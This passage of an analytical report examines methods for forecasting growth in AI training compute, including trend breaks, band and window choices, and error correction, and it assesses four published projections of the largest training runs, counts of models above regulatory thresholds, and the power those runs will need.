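| Frontier, without AlphaGo | Discontinuous | −19.2 | 4.8x | Aug 2018 (Sep 2014 to Jun 2020) |
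| Frontier, with AlphaGo | Kinked | −37.9 | 3.3x | Jan 2018 (Dec 2016 to Jan 2018) |
| Frontier, with AlphaGo | Discontinuous | −44.2 | 4.4x | Jun 2018 (Dec 2016 to Apr 2019) |
| Top ten language models | Kinked | −14.9 | 5.0x | Jun 2020 (Apr 2019 to Dec 2021) |
| Top ten language models | Discontinuous | −15.5 | 6.7x | Jun 2020 (Jan 2019 to Feb 2022) |
| All notable models | Kinked | +6.2 | 5.6x | Dec 2018 (Nov 2013 to Oct 2023) |
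| All notable models | Discontinuous | +9.5 | 4.6x | Dec 2018 (Apr 2013 to Oct 2023) |

If two curves seemed equally plausible beforehand, a difference of D points between their scores corresponds to odds of roughly e^(D/2) to 1 in favour of the one with the better score. For frontier models without the AlphaGo systems, the odds favour a kink over a straight line by about 35,000 to 1, but over a discontinuity by only about 2 to 1. The hyperbolic curve scored worse than a straight line on every record in the table. For notable models as a whole, the straight line had the best score, although many bootstrap samples favoured a break.

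These odds overstate the evidence for a break because the calculation treats each model as independent, but frontier developers buy similar chips and copy one another's strategies. Epoch AI also tested how well each curve predicted models left out of the fit. For the frontier without AlphaGo, the mean squared error fell only from 0.53 with a straight line to 0.51 with a kink. This did not test forecasting, because the omitted models came from the same years as the models used in the fit.

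AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used unusually large amounts of compute for their time. The two segments of a kinked line must meet at the break, so these systems raise the line at that point and reduce the growth rate after it to 3.3x a year. A discontinuous line can drop to a lower level at the break and then rise at 4.4x a year. Epoch AI calls the 3.3x fit the best one in its main text when the AlphaGo systems are included, but its own BIC scores favour the 4.4x fit by about 23 to 1.

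The four frontier fits imply between 410-fold and 2,600-fold growth over five years. Estimates of the growth rate after the break therefore differ widely, even when there is agreement that a break occurred.

The break dates are uncertain because two lines with different slopes take time to separate. If growth slows from 7x to 4x a year, the paths are a factor of 1.75 apart after one year, well within the error of many individual compute estimates. Epoch AI also required at least ten models on each side of a break, so it could not detect one until ten qualifying models had followed it. Even with this rule, the kinked fit for notable models gave an upper limit of 107,494x a year for recent growth, probably because some bootstrap samples put the break in late 2023 and fitted the second line to only a few months of data.

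Epoch AI gives an interval of October 2016 to August 2019 for the 2018 break, but labels it 80% in its text and 90% in its table. Either way, an analyst with six more years of data could not date the break to within two years.

### The cost of extrapolating a surge

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months (about 11.5x a year). Epoch AI later collected about ten times as many data points and found a doubling time closer to six months.

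Compounding GPT-3's training compute at OpenAI's rate from May 2020 until Grok 4's release in July 2025 gives 8 × 10^28 FLOP, about 160 times the estimate for Grok 4. Part of this error comes from the slowdown after 2018, and part from the data behind the rate, which covered only about 15 models. The largest of these was AlphaGo Zero, an outlier.

Extrapolating a slowdown can also produce large errors. Epoch AI's 2022 study found that the training compute of large-scale models had grown only 2.3x a year since 2015 or 2016, doubling about every ten months. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at that rate gives just 2 × 10^25 FLOP by July 2025, about 24 times too low. Growth had slowed, but the study's definition of a large-scale model made the slowdown look much deeper than it does among the running top ten.

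AI hardware had a similar surge more recently. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* measures the combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter. This quarterly total grew about 6x in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Nvidia's new H100 chip led the surge, and the company's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI.

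A forecaster at the end of 2023 who extended that year's growth by two and a half years would have projected an 88-fold increase in quarterly additions by mid-2026. Additions actually grew 2.5x a year, which made the increase about 10-fold. The projection would have been nine times too high even though its starting level was correct.

Such a slowdown takes longer to show up in a cumulative record. Suppose installed capacity is 1 unit at the end of 2022, and additions are 6 units in 2023 and then grow 2.5x a year. Installed capacity grows 7x in 2023, 3.1x in 2024, 2.7x in 2025 and 2.6x in 2026. It grows by an average of 3.5x a year over the four years, although additions grow only 2.5x a year after 2023. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that installed capacity has grown 3.3x a year since 2022, which is also an average over the surge and the slower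 years after it.

The choice between these rates matters for current projections. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world's stock of about 20 million AI chips should double roughly every nine months and reach about 200 million by the end of 2028. Over the same two and a half years, growth of 3.3x a year would give about 400 million chips, and growth of 6x a year would give about 1.8 billion.

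The slower rate may not last either. Epoch AI found some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but it was not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations, because the sales data did not yet include Nvidia's new Rubin chips. There are also signs of faster growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. One quarter from one supplier is poor evidence of a trend, since doubling every quarter would mean growth of 16x a year.

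### Whether compute per model broke its trend in 2025

Each main GPT model before GPT-5 used roughly 100 times as much compute as its predecessor. GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less than GPT-4.5 in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Continuing the earlier pattern would have required about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer.

Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of that size would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Developers had also found a cheaper way to improve their models, by adding more reinforcement learning after pretraining. Both reasons could be temporary. Developers are building more data centres, and reinforcement learning is losing its cost advantage because the amount of compute it uses has grown so quickly.

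You's forecast was that no pretraining run would reach 10^27 FLOP until 2027. If the largest run in January 2027 is exactly that size, the record will have doubled in the 18 months since Grok 4, growing 1.6x a year. Reinforcement learning on top of pretraining, or a larger undisclosed run, would raise that rate.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has given more direct evidence about typical releases. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, presented the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported. Many had used considerably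 less.

The figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. It covers most, but not all, of the year's releases, including some models that advanced the frontier of capabilities. It does not cover unreleased models. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

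Anthropic's disclosure also doesn't show that the training compute of its typical models has stopped growing. In March 2025 the company told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025). The disclosure and the statement about Claude 3.7 Sonnet give only upper limits. If a typical release used 2 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2025 and just under 10^26 in 2026, compute grew almost fivefold without reaching 10^26.

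Total spending on compute has kept growing quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that OpenAI's spending grew about 3x a year. Developers can spend the extra money on serving customers, experiments and additional models, so total spending is a poor guide to the compute used for any one of them.

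Pretraining loss has also begun to fall much faster, but this may have little to do with compute. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the company's latest models. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved rapidly from GPT-5.3 onwards. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates that the loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Better algorithms can lower the loss without extra compute, so the improvement doesn't mean that compute per model surged in 2026. OpenAI tested the loss on a fairly small amount of text, which adds to the uncertainty.

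Reasonable evidence thus suggests that typical releases from some leading developers fell behind the frontier trend in 2025 and 2026. The evidence is insufficient to tell whether the largest run did too, because a developer may have trained a larger model than Grok 4 without disclosing its compute. A fitted frontier trend would also be slow to show a pause. The fit includes only models that reach the running top ten, so if no model qualifies for a year, the fitted growth rate stays the same. A yearly record shows the pause because it counts such a year as 1x, or no growth.

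Analysts should make separate bands for typical releases and for the largest training run. The distinction matters for regulation because California's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations. A projection that assumes every major developer's models grow at the frontier rate could greatly overestimate how many exceed that threshold.

### How quickly a band reacts

Many analysts calculate their percentiles from a rolling window, adding the newest year and dropping the oldest. The table shows these percentiles, calculated with R's default rule, if growth is exactly 5x a year for a decade and then falls permanently to 2.5x.

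| Years since the slowdown | 10th percentile, ten-year window | Median, ten-year window | Average, ten-year window | 90th percentile, ten-year window | Median, five-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7x | 5.0x | 4.7x | 5.0x | 5.0x |
| 2 | 2.5x | 5.0x | 4.4x | 5.0x | 5.0x |
| 3 | 2.5x | 5.0x | 4.1x | 5.0x | 2.5x |
| 5 | 2.5x | 3.5x | 3.5x | 5.0x | 2.5x |
| 6 | 2.5x | 2.5x | 3.3x | 5.0x | 2.5x |
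| 9 | 2.5x | 2.5x | 2.7x | 2.7x | 2.5x |
| 10 | 2.5x | 2.5x | 2.5x | 2.5x | 2.5x |

In the ten-year window, the low rate reaches the new level after two years, the median after six and the high rate after ten. If growth had sped up instead, the high rate would have changed first and the low rate last. The band therefore widens soon after a break, which is useful, but its central path can stay wrong for years. Four years after the slowdown, the median is still 5x, and a five-year projection from it would be 32 times too high.

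In real records, growth also varies from year to year before and after the change. The median then falls gradually through the growth rates of the slower old years before it reaches the new level, and it is harder to tell whether one or two slow years mark a break. The geometric mean reacts sooner than the median but takes the full ten years to finish adjusting.

A five-year window halves the delay, but its estimates are noisier. With the yearly variation of the invented series, a ten-year average is typically off by a factor of 1.2, and a three-year average by 1.4. Over a five-year projection, those errors compound to factors of 2.7 and 6.3. Short windows also make the outer percentiles harder to estimate. By the rank argument, if the years are exchangeable, the next year has only a 67% probability of falling within the full range of the previous five.

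### Choosing a window after a break

*Selection of estimation window in the presence of breaks* (Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann, 2007) showed that keeping some of the data from before a break can give better forecasts than discarding all of it. The older data bias the estimated growth rate towards its value before the break, but they also reduce the estimate's random error.

Suppose two years have passed since the break, and yearly growth varies as much as in the invented series. If growth has halved, an average of just the two new years is typically wrong by a factor of 1.57. Adding one old year reduces this slightly, to 1.54, while using all ten years raises it to 1.80. But if growth has only slowed from 5x to 4x, using all ten years reduces the typical error from 1.57 to 1.31. The frontier slowdown around 2018 was probably closer to this second case, so a forecaster in 2020 would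 have had good reason to keep much of the older data.

This method requires estimates of the break's date and size, both of which are uncertain for AI compute. Pesaran and Timmermann also considered averaging forecasts from windows of different lengths, which avoids relying on a single break date. Averaging is probably more practical for a yearly record. Neither method helps until there are data from after the break.

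### Correcting the forecast after a miss

A forecaster can also adjust the next forecast by the size of the last error, a technique known as intercept correction. The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry studied it in work on forecasting after structural breaks. If growth was expected to be 5x and turned out to be 2.5x, a full correction halves the next forecast. A half correction, measured in logarithms, reduces a 5x forecast to about 3.5x.

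The danger is mistaking an unusual year for a lasting change in the growth rate and correcting for it. The table shows the typical error of a one-year growth forecast if growth varies as much as it does in the invented series, ignoring uncertainty about the old average.

| Correction | Typical error if there was no break | Typical error if growth has halved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Factor of 1.9 | Factor of 2.6 |
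| Half | Factor of 2.0 | Factor of 2.2 |
| Full | Factor of 2.5 | Factor of 2.5 |

A full correction improves the forecast only if the break is larger than the standard deviation of yearly growth, which is a factor of 1.9 here. The half correction is a better compromise, since it adds little error when there was no break. For longer projections, the correction should fade over time, because applying it in full to every year of a five-year path would turn a chance miss by a factor of 1.9 into one by a factor of about 24.

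Correcting the starting level is less risky. Starting each new projection from the latest record removes any past error in the level, but an outdated growth rate can still make the projection too steep or too flat.

### Widening the band after misses

Adaptive conformal inference changes the width of the band instead of its centre. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). After each outcome, the forecaster updates the share of misses used to set the next interval:

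new α = old α + γ × (target α − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. For an 80% interval, the target α is 0.2. With γ at 0.05, each miss lowers α by 0.04, which widens the next interval, and each success raises α by 0.01.

The long-run share of misses approaches the 20% target even if the data keep changing, so the method doesn't require exchangeability. But the guarantee only becomes useful after many forecasts. With these settings, the share of misses after T forecasts can differ from the target by up to 17/T, so it takes 170 forecasts, or 170 years of yearly data, to bring that limit down to ten percentage points.

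A short record also makes the width change in large jumps. With ten past errors, the 80% interval uses the second-largest error. After one miss it uses the largest, and after three misses in a row it becomes infinite. A larger γ makes the guarantee take hold sooner but makes the jumps worse. The method does not correct a biased central path.

### Allowing for a break in advance

Window selection, intercept correction and adaptive intervals can only help a forecaster recover after a break. A mixture of regimes can allow for a break beforehand by giving some probability to a change in growth during the forecast period. James Hamilton's 1989 model of business cycles, in which growth switches between states with estimated probabilities, made this approach well known in economics. An Epoch AI simulation uses a related idea, in which growth reverts to a slower rate at some date.

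Suppose training compute is growing 5x a year, and each year there is a 7% chance that growth falls permanently to 2.5x. After five years, the median increase is still about 3,100-fold, the same as with no slowdown, but the 10th percentile is only about 200-fold. If the yearly chance is 20%, the median falls to about 780-fold and the 10th percentile to 98-fold. Adding ordinary yearly shocks would widen both ranges.

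These results depend heavily on the probability of a break in growth, which past data barely constrain. Epoch AI's frontier data contain one clear break between 2010 and May 2024. If breaks are equally likely at any time, that suggests about a 29% chance of another during a five-year forecast, but the 90% interval runs from 2% to 81%. The analyst also has to choose which growth rates might follow a break. A mixture that includes only slowdowns would have missed both the acceleration around 2010 and the hardware surge of 2023.

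A mixture lets the band account for a possible break in the trend, although it can't predict the date. For compute, it makes sense to give a slowdown more weight at horizons where developers can no longer get extra growth from longer runs or larger shares of existing chips.

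## Four published projections of AI compute and how they have fared

Epoch AI's 2022 projection of the largest training run assumed a mixture of fast and slow growth, and it turned out too low for the record-breaking runs of 2025. Three projections from 2025 are harder to judge. Two forecast the number of models above legal compute thresholds, but the counts of models are incomplete. The third forecasts the power that the largest run will draw in 2030.

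### The largest training run, projected in 2022

Epoch AI assumed that training compute would keep doubling about every six months for some years, then slow to the pace of Moore's law, under which transistor density doubles roughly every two years. The fast rate came from models released since 2010, whose compute had doubled every 5.6 months, or 4.4x a year. The slow rate came from models released before 2010, whose compute had doubled about every 21 months. Because Epoch AI had only 19 models from that earlier period, it averaged the 21-month figure with the usual 20 months for Moore's law.

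They expressed growth as a continuous rate g, for which the yearly growth factor is e^g. A growth factor of 4.4x is a g of about 1.49, and doubling every 20 or 21 months is a g of about 0.40. Three formulas combine the rates:

g_slow = √(g_early × g_20-month)

g(t) = g_fast^w(t) × g_slow^(1 − w(t))

w(t) = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2(R − 2022)²))

Here R is the reversion date, when growth is supposed to be closer to the slow rate than to the fast one. The weight w starts at 1 in 2022 and falls towards 0. If R is 2030, growth slows from 4.4x a year in 2022 to 3.9x in 2025, 2.4x in 2030 and 1.6x in 2038. The post describes w as 1/2 at the reversion date, but the formula gives about 0.61. In this example w reaches 1/2 in mid-2031.

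The reversion date depends on how long spending on compute can outgrow the economy. Fast growth can last longer if the price of computation falls faster, so the analysts described three scenarios and gave each a weight based on their best guess.

| Scenario | Weight | Time for the cost of computation to fall tenfold | Fast growth lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 0.75 | 12 years | About 8 years |
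| Middle of the road | 0.20 | 7 years | About 12 years |
| Bullish | 0.05 | 4 years | About 18 years |

The weighted average is 9.3 years, which puts the slowdown in 2031. The analysts then simulated 10,000 paths. For each one they

1. took a bootstrap sample of the models in each era and refitted the two growth rates;
2. drew a reversion date from the weighted mix of scenarios;
3. blended the rates and projected compute forward from 2022.

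The published formula for a path multiplies the latest growth rate by all the time since 2022. Taken literally, that would leave almost no growth between 2030 and 2040. The published levels fit much better if each year's growth is added to the growth of earlier years.

For 2025 the band ran from 2.1 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, with a median of 7.9 × 10^25. For 2030 it ran from 5 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The results table gives no probability for these ranges, but the post gives 95% intervals for dates from the same simulation, so a reader would probably take the compute ranges as 95% intervals too.

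### What happened in 2025

Grok 4 used about 10^26.70 FLOP, which is 3.6 times the upper limit for 2025 and 6.3 times the median. Part of that gap arises because the 2025 band appears to apply to January 2025, six months before Grok 4. The post's median path passes 10^34.36 FLOP in August 2046, which fits its figures for 2040 and 2050 only if they refer to the start of each year. The table below interpolates between the 2025 and 2030 figures to get a band for each date.

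| Date | Projected band | Median | Largest documented run so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 (Gemini Ultra) |
| Mid-February 2025 | 2 × 10^25 to 1.7 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^26 (Grok 3) |
| July 2025 | 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) |
| December 2026 | 7 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^27 | 9 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) |

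The record was inside the band in January 2025 and above it by the middle of February. It was back inside by December 2026, because nobody has documented a larger run than Grok 4. Any single verdict on the projection therefore depends on the date chosen. Measurement error also matters, since Grok 4 exceeds the July limit by a factor of 1.6 and Epoch AI considers even its most confident compute estimates accurate only to within a factor of three.

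The median for July 2025 was still more than three times too low. Explaining the error requires the paths' starting level, which the post does not state. Working back from the 2025 median gives about 10^24 FLOP at the start of 2022. In Epoch AI's data, this is slightly above the trend line for large-scale models at that date (8 × 10^23 FLOP) and far above the line for all models (6 × 10^22 FLOP). The starting level was probably also close to the record, since *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* finds three notable models above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2021.

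Most of the miss therefore came from underestimating growth. Going from 10^24 FLOP to Grok 4's training compute in three and a half years required growth of 5.8x a year. The fitted rate of 4.4x a year would have fallen short by a factor of 2.7, and the slowdown built into the simulation accounts for the remaining factor of 1.2. If the record at the start of 2022 was well above 10^24 FLOP, more of the miss came from the starting level.

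Other choices from the same data would have done much worse.

| Level at the start of 2022 | Growth per year | Projection for July 2025 | Grok 4 divided by projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend line for all models, 6 × 10^22 | 4.4x | 1.1 × 10^25 | 45 |
| Trend line for large-scale models, 8 × 10^23 | 2.3x | 1.5 × 10^25 | 32 |
| Trend line for large-scale models, 8 × 10^23 | 4.4x | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3.4 |
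| Approximate record, 10^24 | 4.4x | 1.8 × 10^26 | 2.7 |

The projection came far closer than the first two rows. It combined a level near the frontier with the growth rate of the whole field, while each of those rows takes both from the same record, which sounds more principled. The projection did better partly by luck, because the slow rate for large-scale models came from only 16 models and an unusual definition of the frontier.

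The band was also lopsided, with an upper limit for 2025 that was 1.7 times the median and a lower limit 3.7 times below it. Paths in the simulation could slow down but never grow faster than the refitted trend, so they could exceed the median only because the trend itself was uncertain. Epoch AI put its doubling time between 5.0 and 6.2 months. A doubling time of 5.0 months adds 0.23 orders of magnitude over three years, almost exactly the distance from the median to the upper limit. The simulation left out year-to-year variation around the trend. If yearly growth varies as much as in the invented series, a miss as large as the one in July 2025 is only about one standard deviation.

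The post calls its results "projections, not predictions" and describes them as naive extrapolations of past trends. Its main caveat is that Moore's law might break down within a few decades, which would make the later figures too high. So far the projections have been too low. Grok 4 practically reached the lower limit for 2030 four and a half years early. The record for training compute would reach the 2030 median if it grew 2.8x a year from July 2025, but growth of 5x a year would take it to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP, more than twice the upper limit.

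### How many models will pass the legal thresholds

Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning projected the number of models above several compute thresholds up to the end of 2028. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* describes their method, which relies mainly on notable models released from 2017 to 2023. They left out 2024 because its data were still incomplete. The method has five steps:

1. Project the total compute used for AI, with median growth of 4.1x a year.
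2. Assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. Choose the share of that training compute that goes to the year's largest run, between 5% and 50%.
4. Divide the training compute among models of different sizes, using a pattern from past data.
5. Draw models of each size until the compute runs out, then count those above each threshold.

They ran this 1,000 times and reported the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the counts. The pattern in step 4 is

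A(m) = m^k

where m is a model's compute as a fraction of the largest run, A(m) is the share of training compute spent on models of that size or smaller, and k is a random number between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest run take 90% of the compute. Models between ten and a hundred times smaller than the largest take 9%. They get a tenth of the compute but each needs only about a tenth as much, so both groups contain roughly the same number of models.

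That number depends heavily on step 3. Each tenfold range of sizes contains about 56 models if the largest run takes 5% of the year's training compute, but only five or six if it takes 50%. Past shares ranged from about 15% for Google's Minerva in 2022 to 46% for GPT-3 in 2020.

### A growth rate with too little doubt

The total training compute of notable models had grown 6.3x a year from 2017 to 2023. A component forecast made for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, gave 3.4x for all AI compute. Kumar and Manning combined the two rates:

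0.25 × 6.3 + 0.75 × 3.4 = 4.1

They then added random noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 90% of the resulting growth rates lie between 3.3x and 4.9x. The historical rate of 6.3x is more than four standard deviations above the centre, so the simulation should produce growth that fast less than once in 100,000 draws.

This is hard to reconcile with giving the historical rate a quarter of the weight. If the weights were probabilities, with a 25% chance of 6.3x and a 75% chance of 3.4x, the standard deviation would be about 1.26 even without extra noise. Over four years, growth of 6.3x a year compounds to about 1,600-fold, and 3.4x a year to about 130-fold. There are good reasons to expect growth below the historical rate, but the paper presents its intervals as covering uncertainty about growth, and they leave out most of the disagreement between its two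 sources.

The paper shows results for other weights. The table gives the median number of models by the end of 2028, with the 90% range in brackets.

| Weight on historical growth | Central growth rate | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.7x | 150 (88 to 268) | 64 (34 to 123) | 15 (2 to 37) |
| 0.25 (main forecast) | 4.1x | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | 27 (9 to 56) |
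| 0.33 | 4.4x | 178 (106 to 305) | 87 (50 to 152) | 30 (13 to 57) |
| 0.50 | 4.9x | 195 (115 to 363) | 101 (58 to 189) | 41 (21 to 77) |

Changing the weight from 0.10 to 0.50 raises the median by 30% at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but by a factor of 2.7 at 10^27. This is because most large models should be far above 10^25 by 2028 however fast compute grows, while 10^27 should still be near the frontier. The forecast is therefore more robust for the current EU rule than for a stricter one that regulators might adopt later.

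The tables for two of the paper's other sensitivity tests have identical results in every cell, so at least one table is almost certainly a copying mistake. One test gives training a larger share of total compute, and the other gives smaller models a larger share of training compute.

Kumar and Manning also projected how many models would meet thresholds set relative to the largest training run. In the median case, 14 to 16 new models a year come within a factor of ten of that run, with no clear rise between 2025 and 2028. A regulator using such a threshold would have a steadier workload, though the 90% range for 2028 is still 7 to 35 models.

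### A check on the same years

To test the method, Kumar and Manning generated counts for 2020 to 2023 and compared them with the models actually released. All 24 observed counts fell within the 90% ranges, which they considered strong support for the forecast. But they had taken the pattern of model sizes and the share of the largest run from data that included those years. They had also set the upper end of that share at 50% to accommodate GPT-3, so the 2020 results were a weak test of the method.

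The 24 comparisons also provide much less evidence than 24 independent tests would. Half of them use running totals, so a model released in 2021 counts again in 2022 and 2023. In four cases, the method predicted no models and there were none. The check shows that the method can reproduce the years used to build it, but a real test needs counts from 2025 onwards.

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to about the middle of 2025, has 33 entries. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but the analysts could not rule them out. The forecast for the end of 2025 was 32 to 64 models, with a median of 45. There were 24 at the end of 2024, so the first half of 2025 added about nine. Another nine in the second half would give 42, close to the median. If all 22 uncertain models were also above the threshold, the total would be 64, the top of the forecast range.

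The forecast was that 3 to 11 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP, with a median of 7. Epoch AI currently estimates that Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 exceed that threshold. Claude Opus 4 would be a fourth if Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP is right. The count is therefore within the forecast range but near the bottom. It is also sensitive to revised estimates. The mid-2025 list had GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and a later revision moved it above the threshold.

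The forecast for the end of 2026 is 51 to 119 models above 10^25 FLOP and 12 to 38 above 10^26. No public count covers the whole year yet. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which makes the lower part of the 12 to 38 range more likely. However, other developers may have trained several larger models without giving details.

### Epoch AI's tool for the same question

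Epoch AI published its own projection of model counts five weeks later, as an interactive tool. It starts from the compute of the largest training run instead of the total compute used for AI. The tool calculates the largest run's compute by multiplying three inputs: investment in the training cluster, computing speed per dollar, and the length of the run. Its other three inputs are the number of notable models released each year, the number that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and how compute has been spread across models since 2010.

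The conservative, median and aggressive scenarios differ in only three of the six inputs.

| Value in 2030 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training cluster | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in the year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models above a tenth of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total models above 10^26 FLOP | 61 | 235 | 528 |

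The median scenario depends more on past compute growth than its construction suggests. The analysts derived investment growth of about 3x a year by dividing the trends in price-performance and run length out of the growth of training compute, rather than by fitting it to cost records. Multiplying the three inputs together therefore returns the original compute trend of 4.6x a year.

The investment figures are also inconsistent. The tool's path starts at about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025, and five years of growth at 3x a year would bring it to about $730 billion. Reaching only $200 billion requires growth of about 2.3x a year. With price-performance improving 1.3x a year and runs getting 1.13x longer each year, compute would then grow about 3.4x a year, well below the stated 4.6x. Someone who takes only the final dollar figure from the median scenario is therefore assuming slower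 compute growth than the stated rate.

A check on electricity explains part of the difference. In an early version of the scenarios, training all the projected models would have taken more power in 2030 than seemed feasible. Epoch AI therefore lowered the projected cost of the largest cluster by about a third in the median scenario, to $200 billion, and by half in the aggressive one, to $1 trillion, so the top of this band partly reflects a judgement about power supply. Even after the cut, the aggressive scenario needs about 700 gigawatts for training alone, which the analysts called plausible but unlikely.

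The number of models above 10^26 FLOP in 2030 is not very sensitive to investment, because the frontier passes that level early in all three scenarios. It depends more on how many models developers release and how compute is spread among them. Using the spread from an unusual year, such as 2010 or 2017, can change the counts by up to a factor of two. Investment matters much more at 10^28 FLOP, which the first model reaches in 2027 in the aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median one and 2029 in the conservative one.

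Epoch AI backtested the tool by predicting the number of new models in 2024. With data up to 2022, the predictions were off by 5 models on average across four high thresholds. With data up to 2019, they were off by 8.5. For comparison, the number of models above 10^25 FLOP rose from 4 to 24 during 2024. The larger error is respectable for a five-year forecast based on data from before GPT-3. However, the backtest extrapolated training compute directly, so it did not test the investment path, and both versions tested predictions only for 2024. Epoch AI also did not report how often the 80% intervals contained the actual counts.

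The two forecasts of models above 10^26 FLOP are similar in the middle and differ mainly in width.

| Date | Kumar and Manning, median (90% range) | Epoch AI, median scenario |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7 (3 to 11) | About 10 |
| End of 2026 | 24 (12 to 38) | About 30 |
| End of 2027 | 47 (27 to 81) | About 80 |

Epoch AI's outer scenarios for the end of 2026 give about 10 and 80 models, a much wider range than 12 to 38. The wider range is more believable because it allows for large changes in investment and in the number of frontier developers. Both medians for the end of 2025 were well above the three or four models with documented estimates.

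Secrecy may explain some of this shortfall. The tool projects the number of notable models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate, and developers have been publishing fewer details. If they train large models without revealing enough for an estimate, the count can fall below the forecast even though compute has grown as expected. A regulator with access to developers' own figures could find many more models than the public list contains.

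### Power for the largest run in 2030

Epoch AI and EPRI projected the power draw of the largest training run from three growth rates:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in energy efficiency × growth in run length)

More efficient chips do more operations with the same power. A longer run needs fewer chips at once to do the same number of operations.

| Quantity | Past growth per year | Forecast growth per year |
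|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4x to 5x | 4x to 5x |
| Energy efficiency of chips | 1.26x to 1.40x | About the same |
| Length of the run | 1.26x to 1.50x | 1.1x to 1.2x |
| Power | 2.2x | 2.2x to 2.9x |

Using the middle of each forecast range gives 4.5 ÷ (1.33 × 1.15), or about 2.9x a year. Combining the slowest growth in compute with the fastest growth in efficiency and run length gives 2.4x, and the opposite combination gives 3.6x. Compounded over five years, these two rates differ by a factor of eight. If the three quantities vary independently, these extremes are unlikely, and a range with the same probability as the component ranges would be about 2.6x to 3.3x. The ends of that range differ by less than a factor of four over five years.

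The published range of 2.2x to 2.9x is lower than either of these. Its lower end matches the past growth in power, and its upper end is close to the middle of the component calculation. Epoch AI presented the past trend in power alongside the component forecast because it is unclear what developers will do when runs stop getting much longer. They might buy more chips to keep compute growing 4x to 5x a year, which would require power to grow faster than before. Or they might let compute growth slow. If power keeps growing 2.2x a year, efficiency 1.4x and run length 1.15x, compute grows only about 3.5x.

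The largest runs were drawing just over 100 megawatts when the forecast appeared in 2025. From 100 megawatts in mid-2025, growth at 2.2x and 2.9x a year gives about 3.5 and 12 gigawatts by early 2030, somewhat below the published range of 4 to 16 gigawatts. Starting from about 115 to 130 megawatts would close the gap. The published range is labelled as the 10th to 90th percentile, but it behaves like a band made from two constant growth rates and allows little for a single unusually large or small run. The forecasters did not model limits on power supply in detail, and warned that growth at the upper end might not be feasible.

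At the same two rates, the largest run should draw roughly 300 to 460 megawatts by December 2026. Sites big enough for that already exist. Epoch AI put the capacity of the Anthropic and Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1.1 gigawatts in mid-2026, and Colossus 2 has since overtaken it in computing capacity. If one run could fill the largest site, power per site would have to grow only about 1.4x a year from mid-2026 to reach 4 gigawatts by early 2030, and about 2.1x a year to reach 16 gigawatts. Developers could also spread a run over several sites, as Google DeepMind has already done.

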